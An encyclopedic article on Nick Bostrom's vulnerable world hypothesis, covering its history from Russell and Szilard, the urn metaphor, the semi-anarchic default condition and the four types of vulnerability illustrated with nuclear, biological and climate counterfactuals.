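# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the semi-anarchic default condition

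## Where the hypothesis came from and what it says, 1945 to 2019

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that continued technological development will at some point produce something that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present, loosely governed condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named and defined the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

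A few terms recur in the argument. A collective action problem arises when each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union would both have been safer without most of their nuclear warheads, yet neither gave up enough of them to remove the danger. Bostrom puts the world's total spending on nuclear weapons at well over ten trillion dollars. An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one making the choice. For example, makers of chlorofluorocarbons earned money from chemicals that damaged the ozone layer for the whole planet. A risk externality is a chance of harm passed on to others.

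An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as a working design for a hydrogen bomb. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently ruins the future of intelligent life from Earth. A large enough asteroid impact would qualify, and Bostrom also counts a permanent halt to all technological progress, even if it killed no one.

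### Russell, Szilard and the singleton

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, raised a version of the question in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, less than four months after the bombing of Hiroshima (Hansard, 1945). He was certain that the atomic bomb would soon become much more destructive and that it would become much cheaper. He also expected physicists to learn to fuse hydrogen, possibly with an atomic bomb as the trigger, which is roughly how hydrogen bombs came to work. He thought all this was bound to happen if scientific civilization lasted. He asked whether it was "possible for a scientific society to continue to exist" or whether such a society must destroy itself.

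Russell had no faith in paper prohibitions. Nobody could enforce them, and a state that was seriously considering war would lose more by obeying a ban than by breaking it. He was describing a collective action problem, though he didn't call it that. His remedy was an international body that would be the only holder of atomic energy and would be strong enough to fight a great power. The United Nations of 1945 did not come close to this. Viscount Maugham, a lawyer who spoke next, had a more modest aim. He thought it impossible to guard against every future invention, and wanted governments to deal with the secrets they already knew about. Bostrom later took up the problem of future inventions, which Maugham had set aside.

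Russell's version is much narrower than the modern one. He was concerned with nuclear war between states and did not discuss what a private person might do with a cheap bomb. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, still count the speech as arguably an early expression of the VWH. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, they explain that it focused on nuclear weapons because no other technology known at the time seemed capable of causing an existential catastrophe.

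The physicist Leo Szilard had already tried a different remedy, stopping the knowledge from spreading. The US Department of Energy's biographical page *Leo Szilard* dates his idea of a nuclear chain reaction to September 1933. In such a reaction, each nucleus that absorbs a neutron releases more neutrons, which set off further nuclei. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by 1935 Szilard was proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. Szilard had expected resistance, writing that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

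The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the matter urgent. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he suggested physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, had greeted the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but later agreed to go along with the majority. Prominent British physicists promised support. The French group published anyway, reporting in March that fission does release neutrons and estimating in *Nature* on 22 April that each fission releases three to four. That estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

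The refusal of Joliot's three-man team was enough to end the plan, but accounts differ on why he refused. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American report on the bomb project, points to a letter that had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart, who had access to private papers and later interviews, describes several motives. Joliot believed in open science, his team doubted that everyone would keep the pact, they feared losing credit and funding, and an American news release had wrongly suggested that others had beaten them to the result.

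Secrecy later worked for a time. In 1940 Columbia withheld a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and can therefore be used in a reactor. German scientists got the absorption wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, but never obtained enough of it. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper in which he predicted the fissionable element later named plutonium. By that summer a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was screening American papers on fission without government involvement. Weart concludes that late secrecy may be far better than none. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the conditions for secrecy had been unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, a world war gave scientists a strong reason to comply, and the aim was to deny the bomb to an enemy, which is much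 easier than denying it to everyone.

Bostrom had earlier written about the other remedy, Russell's, in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note that appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006. He defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would be a singleton, and a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself might be one too. Many independent agents with different goals could live inside a singleton, as they do inside a liberal democracy.

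All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. But Bostrom also warned that a bad singleton would face none of the checks on a badly run state, which may lose ground to its competitors, lose people to emigration, and have reformers who can point to better examples abroad. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but offered this as an opinion on an open question. The note is about the top of the world order and gives much less attention to the control of individuals, which became half of the argument in the later paper.

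The hypothesis has at least one more forerunner, *Handling destructive technology*, a 2016 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The discussion site LessWrong lists it on its reference page *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. In response to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post about the new paper, one reader remarked that Christiano seemed to have anticipated some of the paper's key ideas and that Bostrom had not acknowledged him.

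The paper first circulated as a working paper in 2018. *弱势世界假设*, the Chinese translation on Bostrom's website (Bostrom 2018), identifies its source as version 3.15, and EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* lists an announcement from 9 November 2018. The journal *Global Policy* published the final version online on 6 September 2019, according to a copy of the publisher's page on the Longterm Wiki, and included it in volume 10, issue 4 at the end of the year. The central definition is identical in both versions.

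### The urn and "easy nukes"

Bostrom begins by comparing human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or both good and bad. The overall result has been very good. Over ten thousand years the human population has grown about a thousandfold, and in the last two centuries incomes, living standards and life expectancy have risen.

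A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody seems to have invented one yet. Bostrom can find no human civilization destroyed by its own inventions, although he mentions local populations, such as the people of Easter Island, who may have caused their own collapse by cutting down their forests. European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia, although those populations had not invented them.

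Bostrom attributes the clean record to luck, because he sees no sign that anyone has been especially careful. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they have no way to un-invent a technology. He uses "technology" to include scientific ideas, ways of organizing institutions, and ideologies, as well as machines. He admits that the metaphor has important limitations, and later critics have challenged it on those grounds.

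Bostrom illustrates the black ball by returning to Szilard and changing one fact of physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass, and asks what Szilard could do if he discovered this in 1933.

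The imagined Szilard can try to keep his insight secret, as the real Szilard did. But few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the knowledge he wants to contain. Meanwhile, ordinary scientific progress makes the insight easier to reach, until an inventive student can work it out. The partial success of 1940 offers little reassurance, because physicists were then guarding measurements that only a few well-equipped laboratories could make, whereas this secret can be stated in a sentence.

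Suppose next that Szilard and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban research in nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban in detail, because the explanation is itself an information hazard, so it must defend the ban legally and politically without its best argument. If it succeeds, it has to close university departments and force out many physicists, who then have the training and the motive to wonder why the research was banned. Some of them will figure it out. Of those, some will tell a colleague to show that they know the secret, and someone who opposes the ban may publish it on principle. Government employees will reveal things by accident, spies will carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries will make the discovery on their own.

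If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of releasing the secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. If each person has a one per cent chance, the chance of a leak is 63 per cent with a hundred people and more than 99 per cent with five hundred. Nobody in the group needs to be malicious. Bostrom and two co-authors had earlier described a special case, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the members of a group share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, and the person who most overestimates the benefits of acting decides for everyone.

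The remaining option is to seize the ingredients. A government would struggle to win political support for this before the first attack. It could probably get that support after nuclear attacks on a few cities, but the task would be close to hopeless. No civilization can do without metal. A government could ban glass production and confiscate windows, but broken glass would remain scattered around for years, and some people would hide batteries before the police arrived. In the meantime, nihilists, extortionists and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Bostrom imagines the survivors living without electricity or glass, under informant networks and police raids, with execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

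That is his optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse, and factions fight nuclear civil wars until society is too broken to assemble another bomb. The danger would remain even then. Survivors would remember the insight because they had seen how important it was, and their descendants could use it as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity. If people forgot it, later physicists would rediscover it.

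The thought experiment is strong evidence that humanity escaped this outcome because of a fact about nuclear physics that nobody chose or knew in advance. No institution of the 1930s was prepared to cope if the fact had been otherwise. In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. But imagining different physics cannot show how many technologies actually have the dangerous combination of properties, or whether any do. "Easy nukes" is also only one way for a technology to be devastating, and the 2019 paper sorts the possibilities into four types.

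### The formal claim

Bostrom first states the VWH loosely, as the hypothesis that the urn contains at least one black ball. In his precise version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world changes its political order enough or, in his phrase, "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

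That condition is his name for the present world order, and he defines it by three features.

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough, in real time, to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states or to protect what they hold in common, least of all when states see their vital security interests at stake.
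3. Diverse motivations. There are a great many actors, both people and states, with the ordinary human range of motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest, for money, power, status or comfort. A few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Because motives vary so widely, almost anything that technology permits is something somebody will want to do or find profitable. Policing is too weak for a state to be sure of stopping that person in time. If the dangerous actor is itself a state, no reliable authority exists above it.

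In the study of international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority over sovereign states. Bostrom's concept of semi-anarchy differs in two ways. First, it is a matter of degree, so a world with stronger treaties and inspectors is less anarchic. Second, it exists within states as well as between them. Even very capable states fail to control everyone inside their borders. Nearly all of them try to prevent murder, but murders still happen. Societies survive this because one murderer can do only so much damage. If individuals had far greater destructive power, the same small failure rate could be ruinous.

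A world government with ordinary police forces would end anarchy in the international relations sense, but it would still be exposed to "easy nukes". Sovereign states with perfect control over their own citizens could avert that danger, but nothing would reliably prevent the states from destroying one another.

### How bad is devastation?

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. In 2019, 15 per cent of the world's population was more than a billion people. As a share of population, that is over twice the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. By comparison with the economic threshold, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered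 within a few years.

These numbers are enormous but well short of extinction, because Bostrom is asking whether the results of staying in the semi-anarchic default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it. A catastrophe doesn't have to cause extinction to be that bad. Someone deeply suspicious of government surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Likewise, a person who values national sovereignty could reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

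Bostrom also names a stricter variant, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), which says that at some level of technology an existential catastrophe happens by default. If the x-VWH is true, so is the VWH, but the reverse does not follow. A war that killed two billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be devastation without being an existential catastrophe. An argument that humanity would survive even the worst war or pandemic may therefore count against the x-VWH without weakening the VWH. The VWH's lower threshold makes it more likely to be true, but also reduces the size of the disaster that can be weighed against the downsides of prevention.

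### What the hypothesis leaves open

According to the VWH, devastation is "extremely likely" if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Bostrom writes that the hypothesis, if true, would be bad news but would not mean that civilization is doomed. Someone who accepts it can consistently expect civilization to do well if they also expect one of these conditions to fail. They may even expect civilization to avoid devastation by luck, since "extremely likely" is short of certain.

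Bostrom uses "stabilization" to mean a change in the world order that prevents a given vulnerability from leading to catastrophe, and the change required depends on the vulnerability. A vulnerability can be temporary. In "easy nukes", it begins with the discovery and lasts until affordable protection arrives or technology regresses so far that nobody can build the device.

The claim also has no date, since the capabilities arrive "at some point", which could be next year or centuries away. This makes the VWH hard to test. Civilization's survival so far is compatible with it, because the dangerous level of technology may lie ahead. A single devastating war would not prove it either, because one event would not show that devastation was extremely likely by default.

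Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) as an open question and does not try to prove it. He writes that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident that VWH is false". This is weaker than believing the hypothesis, because a person who gave it a probability of one in four would also lack that confidence. He claims that the paper's concepts help people see important possibilities, but says these would need further analysis, together with considerations he does not cover, before anyone could draw definite conclusions about policy.

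## The four types of vulnerability in the 2019 paper

Bostrom sorts possible black balls by who does the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a few people who want destruction can easily get the means to cause it. In a Type-2a or Type-2b vulnerability, the people or states responsible have ordinary motives, but a technology gives them an incentive to do harm. Type-0 covers unforeseen accidents. Most of his examples change only one or two facts about the real world.

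### Type-1: destruction becomes easy

Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology "so destructive and so easy to use" that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, actors in the apocalyptic residual make civilizational devastation extremely likely. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if a single attack does more damage. He illustrates this trade-off with three variations on "easy nukes".

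In the "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This is a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might fall just short of Type-1 because most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become a much greater threat. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team and year of work produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Because one success anywhere would be enough to cause this, he expects civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

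Bostrom's examples of groups that might try are Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda in 2001. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would likely have used them. This is good evidence that some organized groups are willing to use such weapons, but two cases are too few to show how common that willingness is.

In the original "easy nukes" scenario, unlike in "bio-doom", one bomb ruins a city but leaves civilization standing. To devastate civilization, a lone attacker would have to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The devastation comes instead from hundreds of people who each destroy one city, with no need to coordinate. The attackers in the original story are nihilists, extortionists and curious people, and Bostrom adds others driven by ideological hatred,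 revenge or delusion. He compares them all to malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, though he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer.

Even if very few people want to carry out an attack, one can become nearly certain if enough people are capable of it. If *N* people are capable of an attack, and each has the same independent chance *p* of carrying one out successfully, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for leaks of Szilard's secret. If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 10 per cent with 100,000 capable people, 63 per cent with a million, and over 99.99 per cent with ten million.

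Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. He gives no source for the figure. The value of *p* would be lower than the share of willing people because some of them would fail.

The chance of at least one attack matters most where one attack is enough to devastate civilization. Otherwise the expected number of attacks, *N* × *p*, is more useful. Ten million capable people would produce about ten attacks, which would be catastrophic in "bio-doom" but well short of civilizational devastation if each attack destroyed one city. In a world of eight billion people, the 15 per cent threshold is 1.2 billion deaths. If each attack kills a million people, reaching the threshold takes 1,200 attacks, and so about 1.2 billion capable people. If each attack kills a billion, about 1.2 million capable people would be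 enough to expect the same toll. Economic collapse might come sooner in either case. A weapon that is a thousand times as destructive is therefore just as dangerous when a thousandth as many people can use it.

The assumption of independence matters a good deal. Suppose the dangerous recipe has only a 1 per cent chance of working, and that if it works, each capable person has a one in ten thousand chance of using it. The average *p* is still one in a million. But with ten million capable people, the chance of any attack is about 1 per cent, because a single flaw in the recipe would stop all of them. If the recipe does work, about a thousand attacks follow.

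Attackers would also influence one another. Bostrom expects the first attack to give many more people the idea, which would raise *p* for everyone else. Governments would respond, which might lower it again. Skill and motive may not be independent. If years of training in virology tend to exclude people with murderous aims, *p* is lower among those capable of a biological attack than in the general public. *p* also has to refer to a period of time, because a chance that looks small for one year can become large over several decades.

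A Type-1 vulnerability requires a destructive technique that many people can use, ingredients that authorities cannot keep from them, and no affordable defence. These conditions may develop at different times. Bostrom notes that a black ball might at first require specialized equipment and take several years to come within an average person's ability. During that time, *N* may be small enough for civilization to avoid devastation by luck.

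### Type-2a: powerful actors have reason to strike

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can cause civilizational devastation and, under the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. With nuclear weapons, for example, the danger arises when a motive that nearly every government shares, such as fear of attack, favours launching them. If only one potential attacker in a million were motivated to start a nuclear war, it would not be very alarming that nine states had the capability.

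In his "safe first strike" example, Bostrom changes the technology of the Cold War. The superpowers' arsenals peaked in 1986 at 70,000 warheads, more than enough to devastate civilization. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the rivalry had become more stable by the mid-1960s, when both sides had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards hitting the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis.

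Submarines were particularly useful for this purpose because an attacker could not expect to find and sink them all in its opening strike. The alternatives had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers continuously in the air, which was very expensive and increased the risk of an accident or an unauthorized attack. Enough hardened missile silos could survive a strike if a country built many of them, but an arsenal that large might be able to wipe out the other side's weapons, which would make that side more nervous. Road-mobile missiles were harder to hit, but the Soviet Union did not deploy them until 1985.

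Bostrom asks what would have happened if some technology had made submarines easy to track. He also supposes that nuclear weapons were more fragile, so that one explosion would destroy other weapons over a much wider area, and that missile launches were very hard to detect, so that neither side could fire back while an attack was on its way. Whichever side struck first would then come through relatively unscathed, or could believe it would.

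A calculation, again only an illustration, shows why this makes a crisis less stable. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival is about to attack. If it waits, its expected loss is *q* × *b*, where *b* is the loss from suffering a first strike. If it attacks first, its loss is *a*, from whatever retaliation and fallout follow. Attacking first gives the smaller expected loss when *q* is greater than *a*/*b*.

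When neither side can find the other's submarines, *a* is nearly as large as *b*, and a government would gain by striking only if it were almost certain of being attacked. If it can sink the submarines first, *a* might fall to a tenth of *b*, and the government would gain by striking even if it thought the chance of an attack was just over 10 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each government a new reason to suspect the other, so *q* rises as the threshold falls. Bostrom cites the strategist Thomas Schelling for the conclusion that mutual fear could easily set off a rush to all-out war. The calculation exaggerates the temptation to strike because it leaves out every moral and political reason for not killing millions of people, but it correctly shows that the temptation grows when submarines become easier to destroy.

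The example has some basis in Cold War history. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the United States "could identify by hull number the identity of Soviet subs" and knew where they were. If that is accurate, stability depended partly on Moscow's mistaken belief that its submarines were safe. Citing the political scientists Lieber and Press, Bostrom adds that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI and drones now threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals.

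Experts disagree about how close the real Cold War came to disaster. Bostrom mentions Lundgren's estimate, based on a collection of near misses, that the chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50 per cent. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability was always very low. The "safe first strike" scenario doesn't depend on who is right, since it requires only that a different technology could have made the odds much worse.

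States could be driven to attack by greed instead of fear. Some scholars believe conquest has become much less profitable in the post-industrial era and that this has helped keep the peace, though others dispute it. A new manufacturing or energy technology might raise the value of physical resources, or population growth might make farmland vital again. If a large nuclear attack brought great economic gains, states would have a reason to start one even when they felt safe.

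Treating a state as a single actor is a simplification. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch extended several levels down the American chain of command. More officers were physically able to launch but lacked the authority. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup leaders at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. If enough people are able to launch, a Type-2a danger begins to resemble Type-1, because one unusual person among them may be enough to cause the catastrophe.

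### Type-2b: small harms add up

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. Bostrom illustrates this with "worse global warming".

Bostrom starts from forecasts, typical of climate assessments in 2014, of 3 to 4.5 degrees Celsius of warming between 2000 and 2100 without significant action to cut emissions. He then supposes that temperature responds several times more strongly to greenhouse gases, so that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming. The problem would also be worse if fossil fuels were more abundant and cheaper, if clean energy were more expensive, or if the climate absorbed emissions for decades with little visible harm and then heated up abruptly. For the threat to be civilizational, he thinks we may also have to assume that nobody can cool the planet by geoengineering.

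He admits that the main version has a problem. Carbon dioxide was at around 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian, against about 410 when he wrote. If the climate had been that sensitive to carbon dioxide, complex life would probably have had trouble evolving, and civilization might not exist. A less far-fetched version involves an industrial chemical that hardly exists in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons, besides their effect on ozone, are very potent greenhouse gases. They could have been useful on a far greater scale, with a delayed and cumulative effect on the climate.

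In a second example, almost everyone can take an action that saves them a fraction *X* of their annual income, but civilization is devastated if half the world's population takes it. Few people would bother at *X* = 0, when they would gain nothing, but more would act as *X* rises. Bostrom suspects that half of humanity would take the action at a small value of *X*, perhaps less than 1 per cent.

For someone who earns $30,000 a year, 1 per cent is $300. Half the world is about four billion people, so one person's restraint removes about one four-billionth of the harm needed for disaster and will almost certainly not change the outcome. Someone who does not hold back gets the $300 either way. Even a person who cares a great deal about civilization may conclude that refusing would be a pointless sacrifice, and four billion people can reason the same way.

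Bostrom's evidence for the low figure is how little most people give to global charity. This evidence is fairly weak because, as he points out, people may accept a much larger loss to avoid contributing to a disaster than to help strangers. Many see doing harm as worse than failing to do good. But the exact figure matters less than it may seem. If people became twice as altruistic, so that the critical value rose from 1 to 2 per cent, the change would avert disaster only where the gain was between those two figures. A technology that offered a 5 per cent gain would still lead to disaster.

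People can also have incentives other than money to cause harm, and the damage can be quick. In the "runaway mob" example, a crowd kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, so people join out of fear and the crowd becomes more dangerous as it grows. Bostrom suggests that an invention, perhaps a financial mechanism built on cryptography, could similarly make criminal enterprises much easier to expand.

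A Type-2b vulnerability arises only when a technology's private benefit appeals to a large share of humanity, its harm falls mostly on others, and no institution can restrain enough of the people involved. Many harmful technologies don't meet all three conditions. Chlorofluorocarbons met the first two to some degree, but states agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom counts as a success.

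### Type-0: a hidden risk

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology whose hidden risk means that its discovery leads by default to "inadvertent civilizational devastation". Bostrom regards it as the limiting case of Type-1, in which no ill-intentioned people are required. Normally responsible people examine the technology with ordinary care and wrongly decide to go ahead. He bases his example on two episodes in the history of nuclear weapons.

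Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe a 1942 meeting at Berkeley where the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing energy that heated more air and caused more fusion. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, went to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. By Compton's later account, they concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945 and did not ignite the atmosphere.

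Teller wrote up the full argument with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946. Fusion releases energy into the hot air, while electrons in the air give off X-rays that carry energy away. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Teller and his coauthors called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor", so ignition would require a value below one.

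Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei and assumed that each reaction released up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Even so, energy losses exceeded the energy released at every temperature they considered. But the safety factor shrank at high temperatures, and they called further work "highly desirable".

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing quantities. According to Wiescher and Langanke, fusion was less likely than Teller's team had assumed, so the risk of igniting the air was even lower than the team had thought. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

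In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea that the bomb test might ignite the atmosphere "absolute nonsense" and agreed that he had been completely certain before the test. He said Compton had never seen his calculations and went on worrying. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had put the odds at slightly less than one in three million, but Bethe insisted that she had misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance. Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but in July 1945 that conclusion depended on theory and on a reaction rate that nobody had measured.

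Nine years later, American scientists did get an important nuclear calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954 they set off Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear device with a new kind of lithium fuel, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Bostrom gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives five to six megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives six to seven. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

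In Bostrom's account, the designers expected only the isotope lithium-6 to contribute, but lithium-7 contributed more. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that exactly how and why they miscalculated is still classified. Fallout made people on nearby islands gravely ill and contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

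The mistake was real, but the designers had partly foreseen the result. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers said the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. They did not expect that yield but wanted safety planning to allow for it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had set the safe distance for aircraft by assuming an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the popular belief that the extra yield caused the fallout on inhabited islands. They argue that the mushroom cloud would have been enormous even at the design yield and would still have contaminated the islands.

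Castle Bravo is therefore strong evidence that the best available estimate can be wrong by a factor of two and a half, but weaker evidence for the kind of error that a Type-0 vulnerability requires, which is a disaster outside the range of outcomes that careful people allow for.

Bostrom combines the two episodes in a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo". If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, and this had been as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, human history would have ended in 1945. He thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the one about atmospheric ignition.

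His cleaner example, "surprising strangelets", doesn't involve weapons. A high-energy physics experiment starts a self-sustaining process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the planet. Physicists have studied this possibility, along with stable black holes and a collapse of the vacuum of space, and have found the risk completely negligible.

Bostrom worries that the analysis itself might contain a hidden flaw. Suppose a safety study puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is badly mistaken, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. This is a good reason to distrust extremely small risk estimates that rest on one argument. It does not show that any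 particular experiment is dangerous, since the chance of a mistake and the risk if the study is mistaken are both guesses.

### Accident or coordination failure

"Castle Bravissimo" is an imperfect example of Type-0, and Bostrom uses it to distinguish bad luck from coordination failure. Suppose that careful calculation had shown a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that finding out for certain would take another ten years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany might be ahead and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might well have proceeded.

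The pressure to test could be strong. In an example with invented numbers, the Americans think there is an 80 per cent chance that Germany will test a bomb anyway, so holding back would lower the risk to the world only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. It would also probably give the Nazis a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The test could therefore look reasonable to the Americans, even though both sides might prefer a world in which nobody tested. The danger would also fall on billions of people who had no say in the decision, which makes it a risk externality.

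Bostrom classes this case as Type-2a, even though the atmosphere would burn only by accident, because powerful actors know of the danger and have incentives to take the risk. The harm is a probability of devastation rather than a certainty. He notes that a race to build superintelligent machines could take the same form.

Bostrom sets a stricter condition for Type-0. The key actors must be willing to proceed even if they are adequately coordinated, because they believe the benefits outweigh the costs. A case doesn't meet this condition if the rivals would sign a binding agreement to wait, were one available, since the disaster would then come from their failure to coordinate. If they would all go ahead anyway and the technology then destroyed them, the cause would be bad luck or misjudgement.

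Real decisions can mix the two. Even "surprising strangelets" involves some coordination problems, since countries may build accelerators partly for prestige, and the scientists who allocate the money may care more about curiosity and less about safety than the taxpayers who provide it. Rivalry can also give people an incentive to take a risk without making them take it, as two stories suggest, though neither is firm evidence. In Buck's disputed account, Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggested that Werner Heisenberg had raised the possibility of a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that this may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb.

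Stronger institutions can help only with certain kinds of failure. Bostrom's definitions of Type-1, Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities all refer to the semi-anarchic default condition, but his definition of Type-0 does not. Even a perfectly coordinated world with flawless police could run a fatal experiment if its best scientists had missed the danger.

| Type | Who acts | Why they act | Governance gap at fault |
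|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | Normally responsible people or institutions | They misjudge a hidden risk and think the benefits are greater | Neither gap directly, since coordinated actors would also proceed |
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups in the apocalyptic residual | Hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity, once destruction is easy | Preventive policing, and also global governance where some states refuse to police |
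| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | Fear of a rival's attack, hope of gain, or pressure to take a known risk before a rival does | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Very many ordinary people, firms or states | Money, convenience, status or fear, with little harm from any single act | Mainly global governance, and preventive policing where harmful acts are hard to observe |

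## Why the paper ends in preventive policing and global governance

The VWH predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. That condition has three features, and removing any one of them would end it. Apart from luck, humanity therefore has four ways to avoid disaster. It could restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. Bostrom argues that the first two offer only limited protection, so he turns to the other two.

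Bostrom wants a general ability to stabilize the world that would work against inventions nobody has thought of yet, including the worst of them. A measure that dealt with half of all possible black balls would be well worth having, but it would not provide this general ability.

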